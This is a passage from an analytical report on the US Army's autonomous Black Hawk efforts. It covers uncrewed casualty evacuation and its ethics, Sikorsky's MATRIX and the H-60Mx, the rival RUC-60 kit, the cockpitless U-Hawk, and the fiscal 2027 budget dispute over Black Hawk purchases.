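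His argument depends on what would happen to the patient otherwise. In Afghanistan the alternative was usually a medical helicopter within the hour, but a large war could be very different. *Autonomous Platforms for Casualty Evacuation* (Nichols, 2024), a review sponsored by the Defense Department, mentions a 2023 Army war game with more than 21,000 casualties in seven days. Medical aircraft could not collect that many people promptly, even if the enemy let them fly.

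At the K-MAX's crash rate, which is only a rough guide, a patient on a one-hour flight would face about a 1 in 2,150 chance of crashing. That risk would be very high for an air ambulance at home, but it is tiny compared with the danger to someone who needs surgery and can't get it. Enemy fire might be a far larger risk than mechanical failure, but it would threaten a crewed helicopter too. Scharre seems to be right about CASEVAC, provided the choice really is between an uncrewed helicopter and no helicopter.

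It is unclear whether the Army ever withdrew the memoranda. Scharre doubted that they bound commanders, since casualty evacuation is the commander's responsibility. But the Defense Department repeated the prohibition in its 2013 roadmap for uncrewed systems, and in 2021 Rugen was still describing a policy against carrying troops without pilots.

### Which patients could fly alone?

In *Advancing Prehospital Combat Casualty Evacuation*, Maddry, Arana, Mora and colleagues (2021) tried to estimate how many patients need a medic during the flight. They reviewed the records of 1,267 wounded US troops whom medical helicopters had carried from the place of injury in Afghanistan to their first treatment centre between January 2011 and March 2014, and counted how many had received a life-saving intervention on the way. They defined such interventions broadly, including oxygen, tourniquets, packing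 a wound, clearing an airway, blood, and drugs given into a vein or bone, according to a summary by the En Route Care Research Center.

About 47% of the patients received at least one of these, and 676 (53%) received none. Maddry and colleagues concluded that roughly half "may have been transported safely" by an uncrewed aircraft.

That conclusion is much more hopeful than some of their other numbers. More than 78% of the patients had at least one complication in flight. About half had moderate or severe pain, 27% had abnormal blood pressure and 14% had low blood oxygen. Since fewer than 22% had no complications, well over half of the patients who received no intervention must have had at least one. Many of them would probably have survived without a medic. Severe pain, for example, is rarely fatal, but a patient in severe pain should still have one with them when there is a choice.

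Every patient in the study also had medical staff on board. Some may have needed no recorded intervention because a medic watched them, adjusted a dressing or kept them still. The study is biased in the other direction too, because someone could have applied many of the tourniquets and dressings before take-off if they had known the patient would fly alone.

In practice, it is hard to identify in advance which patients can safely fly alone. Maddry and colleagues found that blunt injuries, or having the most severe injury in the head or neck, predicted an uneventful flight. Amputations and injuries to the chest, back, groin or legs predicted problems in flight, and about 61% of the patients had leg injuries. A medic under fire would have to judge this with much less information than a researcher has afterwards. The patients who can most safely travel alone may also be those best able to wait,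 which would reduce the benefit of a fast uncrewed flight.

### Rules for a safe ride

Later work has examined the conditions under which a patient might fly alone. Nichols reproduces NATO safety criteria that keep acceleration below 2 g and limit how quickly it builds up. The criteria also include at least three straps on the stretcher, a way for the casualty to get out unaided in an emergency, and vibration no worse than in a current UH-60. The Black Hawk is the vibration benchmark, which gives it an advantage over a small drone, but the published accounts of the manikin flight don't include any acceleration measurements. Researchers have also suggested a "patient-on-board" button that would make an autonomous vehicle move more gently.

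Nichols asks whether sending a patient off alone amounts to abandonment, and also raises a legal problem with using one vehicle for ammunition and casualties. The Geneva Conventions protect marked medical transport, but an army can't fairly claim that protection for an aircraft that is also delivering ammunition. The legal problem also applies to crewed helicopters on casualty evacuation flights, so it isn't an argument against removing the pilots specifically.

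*Rethinking Casualty Evacuation*, a conference poster by Manzo and Walz, both at Army institutions, gives the most direct recent answer to the ethical objection. They consider uncrewed evacuation acceptable when the benefit of fast, safe transport outweighs the lack of care and the danger of enemy interference, which is close to Scharre's position. The hard part is deciding when that condition holds, and they leave this to doctrine that they say the military still has to write. They also want units to discuss the possibility before they deploy, so that soldiers can think about it before they are wounded.

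The Joint Trauma System's current *Joint En Route Care Guidelines* require medically trained personnel for MEDEVAC. A Black Hawk with no pilots could meet the staffing requirement if a medic rode in the cabin, but the medic would have to trust MATRIX, and the Army would be risking a life it had hoped to keep out of danger. When The War Zone asked Bentley about parachute drops with people in the cabin and nobody in the cockpit, he called it "a customer decision".

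### Casualty drones in 2025 and 2026

The Army has since tested much smaller aircraft, including the Royal Navy's T-150 drone in South Korea in August 2025. *From ammo to CASEVAC* (McLean, 2025) quotes officers who hoped such drones might carry the wounded, but the test itself involved supplies.

In May 2026, soldiers in Poland strapped a test dummy to a Flowcopter FC-100, an oversized quadcopter. According to Task & Purpose (2026), the drone can carry 330 pounds for more than five hours. DroneXL (2026) reports that it flew a full-weight dummy through casualty drills alongside Army crews doing conventional MEDEVAC, and that the manufacturer is developing versions for 440 and more than 770 pounds. The NATO criteria call for a payload of over 500 pounds, so the Black Hawk has a clear advantage in size, but it is also a much bigger target and much more expensive to lose.

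In April 2026 the Army also asked companies for a ground robot that could deliver supplies and bring back at least two casualties, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army launches CASEVAC drone program to evacuate wounded under fire* (2026). An Army Medical Command article published by the U.S. Army describes a wounded soldier climbing into a robotic vehicle with no medic present and calls this the reality of combat in Ukraine. That supports the idea that some patients are better off travelling alone than staying where they are. It is weaker support for moving them alone by helicopter, since a ground robot that breaks down can just stop.

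The evidence partly supports the claim that a Black Hawk can evacuate casualties without a crew. One has carried a manikin with nobody else on board, and medical records suggest that some real patients could make the same trip. The evidence does not yet support the claim for medical evacuation, because neither the Yuma flight nor the Michigan flight is known to have included medical staff treating a patient on the way.

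## What has the Army chosen to do since 2022?

On 5 December 2022, seven weeks after the last Yuma flight, the Army chose Bell rather than Sikorsky to build the Black Hawk's successor. It wanted an aircraft that could fly much farther and faster. Bell's design, which the Army now calls the MV-75 Cheyenne II, is a tiltrotor. It takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Sikorsky and Boeing had offered the Defiant X, a helicopter with two rotors on one mast and a propeller at the tail.

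Sikorsky protested, but the Government Accountability Office, which reviews disputes over federal contracts, rejected the protest in April 2023. It found that the Army had reasonably judged Sikorsky's proposal unacceptable because it lacked detail about the aircraft's system architecture. There is no sign that MATRIX's performance at Yuma affected the result.

Even so, the decision deprived Sikorsky of the most obvious way to get MATRIX onto the Army's next aircraft. Bell has also worked on autonomy, and flew its prototype autonomously in December 2019, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Work With H-60Mx Black Hawk To Inform Bringing Autonomy To MV-75*. The MV-75 will have fly-by-wire controls from the start, so it won't need the expensive part of the Black Hawk conversion. Brig. Gen. David Phillips, a senior Army acquisition officer, told reporters that autonomy tests on a Black Hawk would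 speed up the same work on the MV-75. He may have meant only that the Army would apply lessons about sensors and interfaces. Rich Benton, who runs Sikorsky, declined to say which technology the Army would carry over.

The Army plans to equip its first MV-75 unit, with two dozen aircraft, in fiscal 2030. Most of its utility helicopters will be Black Hawks until well after that, and they still offer a clear opportunity to use MATRIX.

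### An Army helicopter with MATRIX

In October 2024 DARPA awarded Sikorsky $6 million to install MATRIX on the Army's experimental UH-60M. Until then the only Black Hawk with the system was Sikorsky's own OPV, a much older UH-60A. With MATRIX on its own aircraft, the Army could run its own tests. Lockheed Martin's *DARPA Taps Sikorsky to Add Autonomy to U.S. Army-Owned Black Hawk Helicopter* (2024) describes the planned aircraft as a "near-exact copy" of the OPV Black Hawk.

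The $6 million paid for only part of a conversion. Sikorsky had supplied fly-by-wire controls for this helicopter under ALIAS in 2020, so the new award covered only the addition of the autonomy system, whereas an ordinary UH-60M would need both.

The Army announced on 20 March 2026 that it had received the finished helicopter, the H-60Mx. According to DARPA (2026), the Army Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM), its research organisation, owns the helicopter and will use it as a flying laboratory. DEVCOM wants to learn which sensors best detect threats, obstacles and terrain, and to write standards for connecting them to the autonomy software and flight controls. The command can also compare flights with one pilot to flights with none.

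The helicopter came with a software development kit that lets other companies connect their own programs and sensors to MATRIX. DEVCOM should be able to try a better lidar or a new route planner without waiting for Sikorsky to build one. This helps the Army, but MATRIX is still Sikorsky's proprietary system, and the kit doesn't necessarily let the Army replace it.

In its handover announcement, DARPA also says MATRIX responded to simulated system failures during the first uninhabited flight in February 2022. DARPA doesn't describe the failures or the responses, but if this is right, the February flights tested more than the accounts published at the time suggest.

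### What has the Army tested so far?

When it took delivery, the Army said its test pilots and engineers would spend the coming months checking how well people on the ground could control the helicopter and how it performed by itself in realistic missions. No results from those tests appear to be public.

Lockheed Martin, Sikorsky's parent company, has publicised one flight, which took place soon after delivery. Its *When Autonomy Flies the Mission* (2026), published on 29 April, reports that two Black Hawks "recently completed a side-by-side fully autonomous flight" with DARPA and the Army. They were presumably the H-60Mx and the OPV Black Hawk, since Defense Daily listed only those two as having MATRIX that month. Lockheed Martin doesn't give the date, the place or the distance between the aircraft, or say whether pilots were aboard.

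Lockheed Martin doesn't report whether the two helicopters responded to each other or each followed its own planned path on schedule. Helicopters can fly side by side on planned paths without detecting each other, but in a true formation, one aircraft has to respond when the other slows down or turns unexpectedly. The company therefore goes too far in calling this proof that autonomous formations are "a flight-ready reality".

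According to the same article, MATRIX has logged more than 1,000 flight hours and more than 500 demonstrations. Those hours are spread across more than 20 kinds of aircraft, from small drones to fighter jets, so the Black Hawk flew only some of them. The total is less than half the hours that two K-MAX helicopters flew in Afghanistan.

The Army used a Black Hawk differently at Project Convergence Capstone 6, its main experiment of 2026. *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes a crewed helicopter launching a drone, which then found and struck a target. This is another way to keep soldiers out of danger, because the crew stays back and sends a smaller, cheaper aircraft ahead.

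### A kit for the whole fleet

The H-60Mx is the main test aircraft for the Strategic Autonomy Flight Enabler, or SAFE. According to the U.S. Army's *US Army soars into future with delivery of first autonomous-ready Black Hawk* (2026), the programme aims to produce a "universal and scalable autonomy kit" for all of the Army's hundreds of Black Hawks that could also be built into future aircraft. The Army reasons that a kit would take less time and money than new helicopters. It would also help crews who stay aboard by taking over difficult manoeuvres and steadying the aircraft when they can't see well.

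SAFE seems to be at an early stage. The Army has announced the goal and the test aircraft, but the program's funding, a date for the first kit, and the number of kits the Army would buy do not appear to be public.

Controls may be the hardest part of making the kit universal. The H-60Mx has fly-by-wire controls, while ordinary Black Hawks have mechanical ones. Replacing those across the fleet would mean taking hundreds of helicopters apart, with each out of service during the work. A kit that kept the mechanical controls would be easier to install but might fly less precisely. The Army hasn't said which approach it prefers.

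It is also unclear whether companies will compete to supply the kit. Sikorsky has a head start because its MATRIX software is already on the test aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *BLACK HAWK® Next* (2026), a description of planned upgrades, presents MATRIX as support for SAFE.

The best hint of competition is a request for information the Army issued in December 2025. *Army Seeks Industry Input on Black Hawk Modernization and Sustainment Program* (Kia, 2025) reports that the Army's utility helicopter office wanted a partnership with industry to add autonomy, among other things, to its UH-60Ms. Companies had until 26 March 2026 to reply. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army launches UH-60M Black Hawk modification initiative* reports that the Army wanted to hear about commercial options and was not prescribing a technical solution.

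The request for information suggests that the Army had not already settled on MATRIX, though such a request only collects ideas and doesn't commit the Army to anything. Kia also doesn't connect the request to SAFE, so the two could end up as separate purchases.

### The rival kit

The Army had already given another team $15 million in April 2025 to convert Black Hawks. Near Earth Autonomy, a Pittsburgh firm, leads the team, with the avionics maker Honeywell as its main partner. They are to turn the UH-60L, an older model, into a cargo helicopter that needs no crew, remote pilot or constant radio link, according to Honeywell (2025).

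The Army chose the UH-60L because it will soon have many to spare. FlightGlobal reports that the Army plans to retire hundreds of them in the coming years, and it already has the mechanics and spare parts to keep them flying. In FLYING's *Army Partners to Automate UH-60L Black Hawk*, Near Earth argues that conversion would turn this surplus into "an affordable logistics workhorse". That makes sense for dangerous supply flights, where the Army should expect to lose some aircraft, because an old helicopter with a relatively cheap kit is easier to risk than a new one.

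Near Earth traces its work to a 2010 Army project in which a Boeing Little Bird helicopter flew autonomously, and it had been working towards an uncrewed Black Hawk since 2021. It calls the converted aircraft the RUC-60, for Responsive Uncrewed Capability, and its flight software Captain. In summer 2025 the team flew a privately owned demonstrator from take-off to landing under automatic control at Tullahoma, Tennessee.

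Further tests took place at Tullahoma on 19 November 2026. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports that operators on the ground, more than 45 nautical miles away, told the helicopter to hold. It also followed the terrain at 300 feet, took off and landed by itself, and checked rough landing areas for slopes and other hazards. A long-range lidar let it detect obstacles sooner and change course around them.

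The OPV Black Hawk flew lower at Yuma, but the lidar and landing-site checks address its ability to find real obstacles and judge whether the ground is safe to land on, two of the biggest gaps in the record of its 2022 flights.

Ryan's report on the November tests is based on a company announcement and doesn't mention whether anyone was on board, what obstacles the lidar found, or how much cargo the helicopter carried. Near Earth is aiming for a payload of 8,000 pounds. The company claims that Captain can fly without GPS or communications, but Ryan doesn't describe a test of either, and the long-distance commands needed a working link.

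| | H-60Mx | RUC-60 |
|---|---|---|
| Base aircraft | UH-60M, the model the Army still buys | UH-60L, an older model the Army is retiring |
| Autonomy software | MATRIX | Captain |
| Flight controls | Fly-by-wire | Four-axis autopilot on the 2025 automated flight |
| Purpose | Research for a fleet-wide kit, with or without pilots | Cargo flights without a crew |
| Announced award | $6 million to add MATRIX to a helicopter that already had fly-by-wire | $15 million to develop a conversion kit |
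| Flights with nobody aboard | None reported, though the similar OPV Black Hawk has made several | None reported |

The kits differ most in how the software moves the controls. Sikorsky replaces the whole control system. For its automated flight in 2025, Near Earth's team used a commercial autopilot made by Moog, which can command pitch, roll, yaw and the rotor's overall lift. The autopilot is probably cheaper and quicker to fit, and it is closer to the removable kit that DARPA wanted in 2014, but it may give less control in turbulence or with a heavy load slung below. The final RUC-60 could use a different system, since Honeywell also makes fly-by-wire equipment and mentions it in its announcement.

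The two companies' software may have more in common. Near Earth describes its Captain software as deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same commands, and Sikorsky says it keeps machine learning out of MATRIX's critical decisions.

Both companies also have to replace what crews do besides operating the controls. FlightGlobal gives the example of communicating with troops near a landing zone, who may use coloured smoke, infrared strobes or hand signals to show a pilot where to land. A tablet can replace some of this if the soldier carrying it is alive and the link works.

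On present evidence, MATRIX is more mature than Near Earth's Captain, because it has flown a Black Hawk with nobody aboard and Captain apparently hasn't. Near Earth may have the better plan for cheap cargo flights. The Army has not had to choose between them, since the H-60Mx is a test aircraft and the RUC-60 is meant to deliver cargo eventually.

### Fewer new Black Hawks

In its fiscal 2027 budget request, the Army proposed cutting the money for buying Black Hawks from about $913 million to $39.3 million, enough for one helicopter. Army leaders said the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had shown the value of cheap drones, and that they were reconsidering which jobs still needed a crewed helicopter, according to Fox News. The Army was also cutting about 6,500 aviation posts over two years.

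Some Republicans and Democrats in both chambers resisted the plan, though lawmakers split mostly by committee. Rosa DeLauro, a Democrat from Connecticut, where Sikorsky is based, complained that the plan would effectively shut down production of the Army's current aircraft. Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, conceded that parts of the Army's wider reorganisation needed "another look".

In each chamber of Congress, the request goes to the armed services committee, which writes a policy bill authorising purchases, and the appropriations committee, which writes the bill that provides the money. Both House committees wanted to restore funds for more Black Hawks. The armed services committee approved its bill on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the appropriations committee passed its bill by 34 votes to 27 on 24 June.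 The Senate Armed Services Committee instead kept the Army's cuts, according to Defense Daily's *SASC’s FY ‘27 NDAA Sticks With Army’s Plan*.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was the last to act. It released its final five spending bills on 16 November, more than six weeks into the fiscal year, and its defence bill was still a draft the day before. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warned that the services "should resist dramatically changing" their purchases from year to year. The Army's Black Hawk request seems to be a good example of what the committee had in mind. In mid-November, Congress had still not decided how much money the helicopter would get.

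Meanwhile, the Army kept buying Black Hawks, ordering 16 more UH-60Ms in 2026 under a $234 million award, according to Shephard's *New US Army UH-60M Black Hawk order bridges uncertain path to MV-75*. Sikorsky and the Army had not yet agreed on the contract's final terms, so dividing $234 million by 16 may not give the true price of a helicopter. *Sikorsky, US Army agree flexible Black Hawk production contract* (Swagath, 2026) describes an agreement that starts with 16 aircraft and allows for more. The order keeps the factory working while Congress and the Army argue about what comes next.

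The cuts could either help or hurt the case for an autonomous Black Hawk. The Army intends to fly the UH-60M well beyond 2050, and if it buys few new ones, it has more reason to improve those it owns, which favours adding an autonomy kit. But money is moving towards small drones, and a commander who has enough of those may not need an uncrewed Black Hawk for every dangerous delivery. The strongest remaining reason to use a Black Hawk is that it can carry a larger load.

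### The Black Hawk with no cockpit

Sikorsky has built an aircraft based on that argument. In October 2025 it unveiled the U-Hawk, a UH-60L in which cargo doors and a ramp replace the cockpit. Lockheed Martin (2025) reports that the conversion took 10 months and increased cargo space by 25%. The helicopter uses MATRIX with what the company calls a low-cost version of its fly-by-wire controls. Sikorsky says it could lift up to 10,000 pounds, or carry a pod of six HIMARS rockets or a ground robot that drives down the ramp.

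Unlike the other conversions, the U-Hawk can't be flown by a pilot on board. Nobody could fly it home if the software failed a check, and early tests can't have a safety pilot in the usual seat. In exchange, the Army would get more room and wouldn't have to maintain unused cockpit equipment.

The U-Hawk does not appear to have flown yet, as there is no public report of a flight. In March 2026 Sikorsky was still completing the first one and hoped to fly it within the year, according to AIN's *Three Sikorsky Demonstrators Target First Flights in 2026* (2026). In October the company's plans for keeping the Black Hawk in service until 2070 still included the U-Hawk, according to Valduga's *Sikorsky quer manter o Black Hawk em operação até 2070* (2026).

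There is no report of an Army order either. When Sikorsky unveiled the aircraft, Shephard's *AUSA 2025* (2025) noted that the military had no apparent requirement for such a large uncrewed aircraft. Sikorsky built it to show what was possible and hopes demand will follow.

### Has the Army decided to field one?

The Army has not announced a decision to field any autonomous Black Hawk, published an order for operational aircraft, or named a unit that would receive them. It has one experimental helicopter, a programme to develop a kit, and a contract with a second supplier. Honeywell says the $15 million project is meant to "develop and field" a converted UH-60L, but that is the contractors' stated goal.

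Progress has been slower than Sikorsky's publicity suggested. The company declared MATRIX ready for the Army in 2022, but more than three years passed before the Army received one helicopter with the system. The Army then described the technology as ready for formal evaluation, which is still far from combat readiness.

Phillips expects tests of the H-60Mx to settle practical questions first, such as which sensors to use and how the autonomy software should communicate with the flight controls. Benton told Defense Daily that the tests would probably help the Army decide how many Black Hawks to convert to MATRIX or buy with it installed. He doesn't foresee "a world where all Black Hawks are flying autonomously", but he believes that within 10 years autonomous aircraft will take over some missions that Sikorsky's helicopters fly now, a change he called "inevitable". He has a commercial interest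 in selling helicopters, and his forecast doesn't cover whether the Army will be among the first buyers.
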